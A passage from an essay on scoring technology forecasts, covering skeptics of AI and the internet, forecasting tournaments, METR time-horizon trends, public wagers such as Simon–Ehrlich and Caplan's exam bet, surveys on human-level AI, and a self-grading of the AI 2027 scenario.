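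Dreyfus's broader claim did not hold up. He doubted that neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules, could generalize as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models have no body and handle ambiguous sentences very well. Dreyfus gave no dates, so nobody could say when his claim had become false, and he was easy to quote for decades after the kind of AI he first criticized had gone. Marcus still uses Dreyfus's image of climbing to reach the moon. He ended *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* by saying the field was still mostly chasing "ladders to the moon".

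### Two doubters of the internet

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had tracked down a hacker who broke into his laboratory's computers. In February 1995 he wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher and no computer network would change how government works.

Clifford Stoll's reasons for doubting the internet were accurate descriptions of it in 1995. It was a heap of unedited data with no reliable way to find anything, and when he looked for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he spent fifteen minutes sorting through hundreds of files. Online shopping had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, and his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. But Amazon opened that July, and Google followed in 1998. American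 newspapers, which he said no online database would replace, sold about 58 million copies on a weekday in 1995 and about 21 million in 2022, counting digital ones. He was right that computers would not replace teachers, and he later cheerfully admitted he was wrong about the rest.

Stoll mistakenly treated the internet's missing parts as permanent, though many people could get rich by supplying a search engine or a secure way to pay. Asking who had an incentive to fix the problem would also have helped with Marcus's lists of errors, since AI companies have every reason to fix a mistake that a critic has just publicized. It would have helped Brooks's critics too, because the obstacles to a robot that can lift an old person out of bed are partly physical, and work on them attracted much less money.

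Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, made a much riskier prediction in December 1995, when he wrote in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He thought that traffic was outgrowing the network and that providers charging a flat monthly fee would not earn enough to expand it. He also warned of security breaches and the power of telephone monopolies. His worry about capacity was not silly, and millions of America Online customers did lose service for 19 hours in August 1996. But the network as a whole kept growing, and in 1997 Metcalfe blended a copy of his column with liquid and drank it in front of an audience.

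Metcalfe is the only skeptic here who named an event and a year, so his prediction could fail by being too bold. Forecasting no change would have been much more accurate, and so would extrapolating the exponential trend. His prediction was still better than most in that everyone agreed a year later on what had happened.

### Robert Gordon's numbers

The economist Robert Gordon doubts that new technology will raise living standards as fast as it once did. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity, running water and the car, transformed nearly every part of life and could only do so once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet and has not become faster since. Computers changed communication and entertainment but left food, clothing and housing much as they were, and they raised productivity quickly only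 from about 1994 to 2004. He once asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets.

He added that other forces would slow growth further, including an aging population, stagnating education, inequality and government debt. He expected little from technologies of the time such as 3D printing, driverless cars and AI. He was right that 3D printing would help designers more than mass production.

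Gordon also forecast that from 2015 to 2040, output per hour of work in the United States would grow by 1.2% a year and output per person by 0.8%. In the first ten years, output per hour has grown by roughly 1.5% a year and output per person by roughly 1.7%.

His forecast of 1.2% annual growth in output per hour was closer to the outcome than a "no change" forecast based on the decade before he wrote, when growth averaged about 1.0% a year. It was further from the outcome than one based on the whole period since 1970, when growth averaged about 1.6% a year. A longer record also gave better forecasts of technology costs in Farmer and Lafond's tests.

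AI does not yet explain the difference. Marcus quotes an August 2026 Bloomberg report that the San Francisco Fed's latest estimates of total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by extra workers and equipment, compare badly with the dot-com years. That fits Gordon's view of innovation. His forecast for output per person is doing worse, mainly because hours worked per person did not fall as he expected. For his average of 0.8% to hold through 2040, output per person would have to grow by only about 0.2% a year from now. Growth in output per hour would need to slow to about 1.0%, its rate when he made the forecast.

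## Putting the same questions to both sides: AI tournaments and wagers

Kurzweil, Brooks and Marcus each wrote their own list of predictions, and none of them answered the others' questions. We can't rank them by their scores, because a score depends partly on how hard the questions are. Even a forecaster who states an event's true chance *q* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. That is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. Someone who says 10% for a string of 2% events expects about 0.03, which is far better than the score of someone who correctly says 50% for coin flips.

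In a fair comparison, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions, with the same deadlines and resolution criteria. They also answer at about the same time, because later forecasters know more. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, from 2% to about 24%. Anyone who forecast scores on that test the day after the announcement had a large advantage over someone who had done so the day before.

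### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. The organizers rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for being accurate.

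The participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had come due by mid-2025. They stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
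| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results have largely the same cause: language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. Together they are therefore worth little more than one question as evidence, and favor the experts by a factor of only about two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

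Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Neither general optimism nor general doubt would have given anyone a good score on both.

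Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters beat neither of two mechanical baselines, one that repeated the current value and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting no change does well on both. Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancel. Even so, there was only weak evidence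 that the median beat the no-change baseline, and none that it beat the trend baseline.

The organizers had also hoped to learn whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so these track records do little to settle the argument about AI risk. But the test was weak, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which makes any real correlation look smaller. More questions come due in 2030.

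### A year of AI forecasts from 421 people

The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, mostly before they had seen a chatbot. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked people to forecast just one year ahead. It recruited 421 participants through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group, later analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

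The respondents seemed more likely than most people to overestimate AI. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied it, mostly for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
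|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
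| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer than a forecast of "no change" on every row except the last, a better result than the 2022 participants achieved. It was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Judging by their written reasons, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test.

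Revenue was the worst miss among the numbers people were most likely to care about. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. So a very bullish group still underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow, while greatly overestimating how much the public would worry about AI.

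The survey had one set of yes-or-no questions, on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time. Respondents did not show the skill here that they had on benchmarks, though three questions about one company are too few to prove much.

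About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average, 77% of the ranges did, varying from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The group was therefore better calibrated than the energy experts, whose ranges were usually too narrow.

Epoch AI then split the respondents into those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. The two groups were thus about equally good at forecasting a year ahead, despite disagreeing about the next two decades.

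One explanation is that the two groups don't mainly disagree about benchmarks. Some people expect test scores to rise quickly but still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that high scores lead to machines that can do real jobs. A survey made mostly of benchmark questions can't distinguish them from people who expect human-level AI sooner. Questions about revenue, or about how much work companies hand over to AI, would test the disagreement more directly.

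### The time-horizon trend meets its forecasters

METR's time horizon is a cleaner test because it is a single number that METR measures repeatedly and people on every side have tried to forecast. The trend has changed a good deal since METR first published it.

| METR's measurement | Doubling time | Longest horizon at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | 196 days on the combined series | About 5 hours |
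| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | About 27 hours |

The January figure comes from METR (2026), which had added longer tasks and combined the new results with its older ones. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 didn't change, but recent models were already improving faster.

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from 50 minutes in March 2025 would have given a forecast of about six hours after 20 months. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, more than four times as long, though on harder tasks. The extrapolators' baseline was therefore too low. An early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, was also too cautious. It calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

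The strongest remaining doubt is about the human task times. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to every error he could test, but he could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would appear to have grown more slowly than they did. MIT Technology Review questioned how much the horizon covers, because companies train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, and it is unclear how far the gains carry over to other work. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

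*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that forecasts this trend. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, to answer a new set of questions every month. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

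In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Nearly all the progress the panel expected for the year had therefore happened by 8 May.

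The experts seem to have extended METR's old trend, which was out of date. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling every seven months, exactly the old rate. The experts also expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, while the superforecasters expected it by 2028. Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, is less than one and a half doublings away from eight hours, which would take about ten months at the old pace or five at the new one.

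An earlier round had a similar result. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of a coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 such problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still almost five years too late, but the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

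The panel has been learning from this. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its members raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts did.

### How Cotra marked her own year

Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, making her one of the few people with a good score on questions someone else wrote. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below it and a 20% chance of one above it. METR's 27 hours is well within that range.

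She had made ten other predictions in January. For each of five kinds of work, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. On 13 August she graded them all in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

| Kind of work | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 at the level of a top player after 50 hours: not done |
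| Organizing | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | A text adventure as good as the classics: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

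If her probabilities were right, AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At a steady rate, that meant three by mid-August, and she counted about four, including the doubtful cases. This fits her conclusion that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. But the difference is only one task, and it depends on counting the paper. By then, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs. Readers objected that the systems could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", since she had been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it.

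Cotra is unusually open about how she scores her predictions, and she has reason to be careful, because the first ones to be met were also the easiest to specify. She noted that AI is better suited to clearly specified tasks than to most real work, so her ten tasks probably overstate general progress. The two tasks about organizing events, where reliability and judgment matter most, are the furthest behind.

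### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved by 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would solve one of the other six or substantially help to. This was the boldest question the panel was asked, and it was resolved much sooner than almost anyone expected.

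| Forecast made in August and September 2025 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| One solution every 25 years, by anyone | 9% | 19% | 46% |

The expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The last row is a baseline without AI, which assumes that solutions keep arriving at a rate of one every 25 years. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/25). Up to 2030, the median expert's forecast is almost identical to this baseline.

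The experts' forecasts varied widely around that median. For 2030, the most confident quarter gave a probability of at least 50% and the least confident quarter 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts answered that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems.

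On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The computing cost at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the volunteers who maintain Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed it. Hassabis's prediction had the wrong company and was about two months early. The skeptics on the panel had mostly given reasons that, if correct, would have held for decades.

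Yet the experts may still be scored as correct about 2027. The question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, read the Clay Institute's prize rules and found that a solution must appear in a suitable journal, survive at least two years, and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so he gave 2027 only a 2% chance.

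His reading looks good so far. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize because people must understand the proof, beyond having a computer check it. If the question requires the institute's full approval, it will almost certainly resolve "No" for 2027, and the experts' 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the institute only has to acknowledge that a solution exists, the question will resolve "Yes" and the same 10% will score 0.81. Mayland's 2% will score nearly 0 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second. Under the strict reading even 2030 is uncertain, since the award for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the proof.

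Forecasters who doubted AI's ability and forecasters who had read the question's exact terms gave similarly low numbers, so we can tell them apart only by their written reasons, not by their scores. We should credit Mayland's group with understanding the question and the other group with being lucky in its wording.

Other crowds' forecasts were no earlier. In June 2026, 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for a stricter event, an AI solving one of the problems independently and publishing in a peer-reviewed journal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still predicted 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis a week before the proof.

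### Simon against Ehrlich, and how a wager works

A tournament needs an organizer, but any two people who disagree can make a wager. They have to settle on one question, one deadline and the odds, and the odds reveal a probability. Someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

A person who risks $100 to win $300 is acting as though the chance is at least 25%.

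The best-known wager between forecasters began in 1980. Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to make raw materials scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find substitutes and better methods, and he let his opponents choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

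Both men extrapolated from a trend, Ehrlich from population growth and Simon from the long decline in the price of materials. The wager tested which trend mattered more for metal prices over one decade, and metal prices swing a great deal. The economist Katherine Kiel and two co-authors later replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 on and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. Simon won fairly, but a different starting year could easily have given Ehrlich the same reputation for being right.

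In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon turned it down, saying that the trends measured the conditions people live in, while he was predicting how well people would live. Even two people who have argued for years may not find a single number that measures what they disagree about.

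### Caplan's winning streak and the exam he lost

Bryan Caplan, whose 23 straight wins Luu counted, usually bets that something dramatic won't happen. In 2008 he bet that no large member country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so he won by a month. It was reasonable to think a break-up unlikely within twelve years, but the win doesn't show that he foresaw what Britain would do.

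Caplan's streak is still evidence of skill. If each of the 23 bets had been a coin flip, the chance of winning them all would be about one in eight million. But if he chose bets that he had a 90% chance of winning, the chance would be about 9%, and at 95% it would be about 31%. The record shows that he is very good at finding people who will accept poor odds on a dramatic prediction. This skill resembles that of the doubter in the earlier example who says "no" to every announcement, except that Caplan gets paid only when someone disagrees with him.

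Caplan's streak ended with a bet on AI. In January 2023 ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms, and he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, at even odds, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and earned an A on the same midterm. Caplan lost the bet years before its deadline. He had judged a fast-moving technology by its current version, as Stoll did with the internet, and the six-year window left plenty of time for it to improve.

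Scott Alexander won a bet on AI progress, though he claimed victory too early. In June 2022 he bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder. Three months later he announced that he had won. Although the bet had written terms, readers disagreed with him about whether the pictures matched the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. A newer model met the terms in 2025, just before the deadline.

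### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry about the dangers of AI, argued over how suddenly it would arrive. Christiano expected rapid but fairly smooth growth that a careful person could extrapolate, while Yudkowsky expected jumps that could not be extrapolated from past trends. They looked for something measurable to disagree about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold medal score by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked their credibility on the outcome, but no money.

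Two AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won his wager with Christiano. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. If no AI had reached gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He had given that less than 4%, and every system failed on the problem that year.

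Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold was unlikely, as had the 2022 tournament's experts, who gave it 8.6%, and its superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the closest of the four. That may not support his larger theory, because a single contest can't distinguish a sudden jump from a smooth trend that was steeper than Christiano expected.

### Marcus's open offers

Marcus has tried to bet with more prominent opponents, and few have accepted. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence, defined by a list of tasks, would not arrive by the end of 2029. In April 2024, just after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Musk accepted neither bet, and Marcus would plainly have won the second. We can't infer from Musk's refusal that he secretly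 agreed with Marcus, though, since a million dollars is too little to matter to him either way.

Marcus did make a wager with Miles Brundage, which runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if he has more than a 91% chance of winning. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. AI must do at least one of these for Brundage to win, because it can miss only two of the ten.

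Marcus will probably win, but his win would be weak evidence about who has the better view of AI. Someone who gave AI a 60% chance of completing eight tasks, which is far more bullish than Marcus has ever been, should still take his side of the bet. A Brundage win would be strong evidence against Marcus's position, because Marcus considers that outcome very unlikely.

### How many bets it would take

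Wagers are also slow to settle. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) mentions in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in March 2026 he won a bet about autonomous vehicles that he had made with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010, so it took sixteen years to get one result.

A single result can refute a confident claim, but it can't establish that the winner forecasts well in general. Caplan's exam bet showed that AI improved far faster than he had assumed, and Simon's win showed that a growing population need not make metals more expensive within ten years. Winning 60% of even-money bets would be an excellent rate against informed opponents, but it would take about 150 bets, on average, before the evidence favored a true 60% bettor over a 50% bettor by 20 to 1. Caplan has published a few dozen bets, and nobody else discussed here has more than a handful.

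## Judging forecasts that have not come due: human-level AI and the singularity

The boldest AI forecasts concern human-level AI, meaning machines that match people at nearly all mental work, and the singularity, the point at which such machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The forecast dates have not arrived, so nobody can score their accuracy yet. But a forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2027 usually expects certain developments before then, and some of those are already due. We can check whether those came true, whether the forecaster's method has worked before, and whether each change of date followed from new evidence.

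### Sixty years of dates

Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast came true thirty years late, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

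Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising this for decades, he specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but the 2030 date has not yet passed.

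Kurzweil gives 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, and 2045 for the singularity. He calculated the second date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), projecting that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as he thought all human brains perform together. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

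These forecasters used different methods. Simon and Minsky generalized from early programs that did well on small problems, which Dreyfus mocked as climbing a tree to reach the moon. Vinge and Kurzweil extrapolated the fall in the price of computing, a trend with a good record. Their weak step was inferring intelligence from computing power, because nobody had any data linking the two in 1993.

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil's first date. Each staked $10,000 for charity, so each was acting as though he had at least a 50% chance of winning. Kapor argued that a machine without a human body and human experience could not keep up the conversation. Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness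 must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an easier version of the test, with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character. The bet's two-hour interviews would give judges far more chances to catch a mistake, but Kurzweil's side looks much better than it did in 2002.

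### What 95 predictions have in common

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they took 257 published predictions about AI, found 95 that gave a timeline, and reduced each of those to a single date. More than a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and both groups' predictions resembled those that had already failed. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death.

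AI Impacts, a research group, corrected errors in the collection in 2015 and came to a less bleak conclusion. The label "expert" had covered people with quite different views. Researchers working specifically on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists were about as optimistic as the general AI researchers. AI Impacts also estimated that the median date in public statements is less than a decade earlier than in surveys, because people who predict exciting dates are more likely to publish them.

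The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range or old. Someone who said every year from 1965 that AI was twenty years away would have been wrong about 1985 and 1995 but could still be right about the 2030s. The clustering shows that most of these people did not calculate their dates, which is a reason to ignore the dates but not to expect AI later.

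Surveys avoid some of this selection because the researchers choose whom to ask. In the main series, respondents estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, and her colleagues have run this survey three times. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier run a survey with a similar question.

| Survey | Answers | Date with a 50% chance | Years away |
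|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date for human-level AI barely changed in the six years before ChatGPT, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year. The 2023 respondents were also asked when machines could do every occupation, which ought to have nearly the same answer, and they gave 2116. The 69-year gap between the two wordings suggests that most of them had no settled view.

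Metaculus users, who have a looser definition of general AI, gave a median of 2033 in February 2026.

### AI 2027 at 65% speed

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is more useful than any survey for judging forecasts because it includes many dated steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described, month by month, how a leading AI company might automate its programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo had used this method once before, in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), where he correctly expected popular chatbots and AI assistants but also expected the internet to split into separate zones of propaganda. That is a good record, but it covers only one scenario.

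The team marked itself in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The grade is a ratio of times:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI actually reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as the scenario described.

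The grade also implies new dates for the takeoff, which the story starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. The authors put the takeoff somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The forecasters grouped the predictions by category first so that computing power would not dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. This is sensible, because the uncertain part is what a given amount of computing power can achieve. They also chose the less flattering method, which is unusual for people grading their own predictions.

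Some grades depend on which version of the prediction is used. The graph of time horizons that the team originally shared contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected path from the same model predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the February post, later added a note that data up to July pointed to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the improvement came from removing some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the worst misses. They named public concern about AI as their biggest error and wondered whether they should have measured it differently, because AI seemed more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that a forecaster's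 impression of what people talk about is less reliable than the poll the forecaster chose in advance, which seems right.

The newest figures pull in opposite directions.

| Quantity | AI 2027 or its model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, 31 October) |
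| Leading company's value, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | About $1 trillion (Anthropic's planned share sale) |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Under 27 hours for public models |

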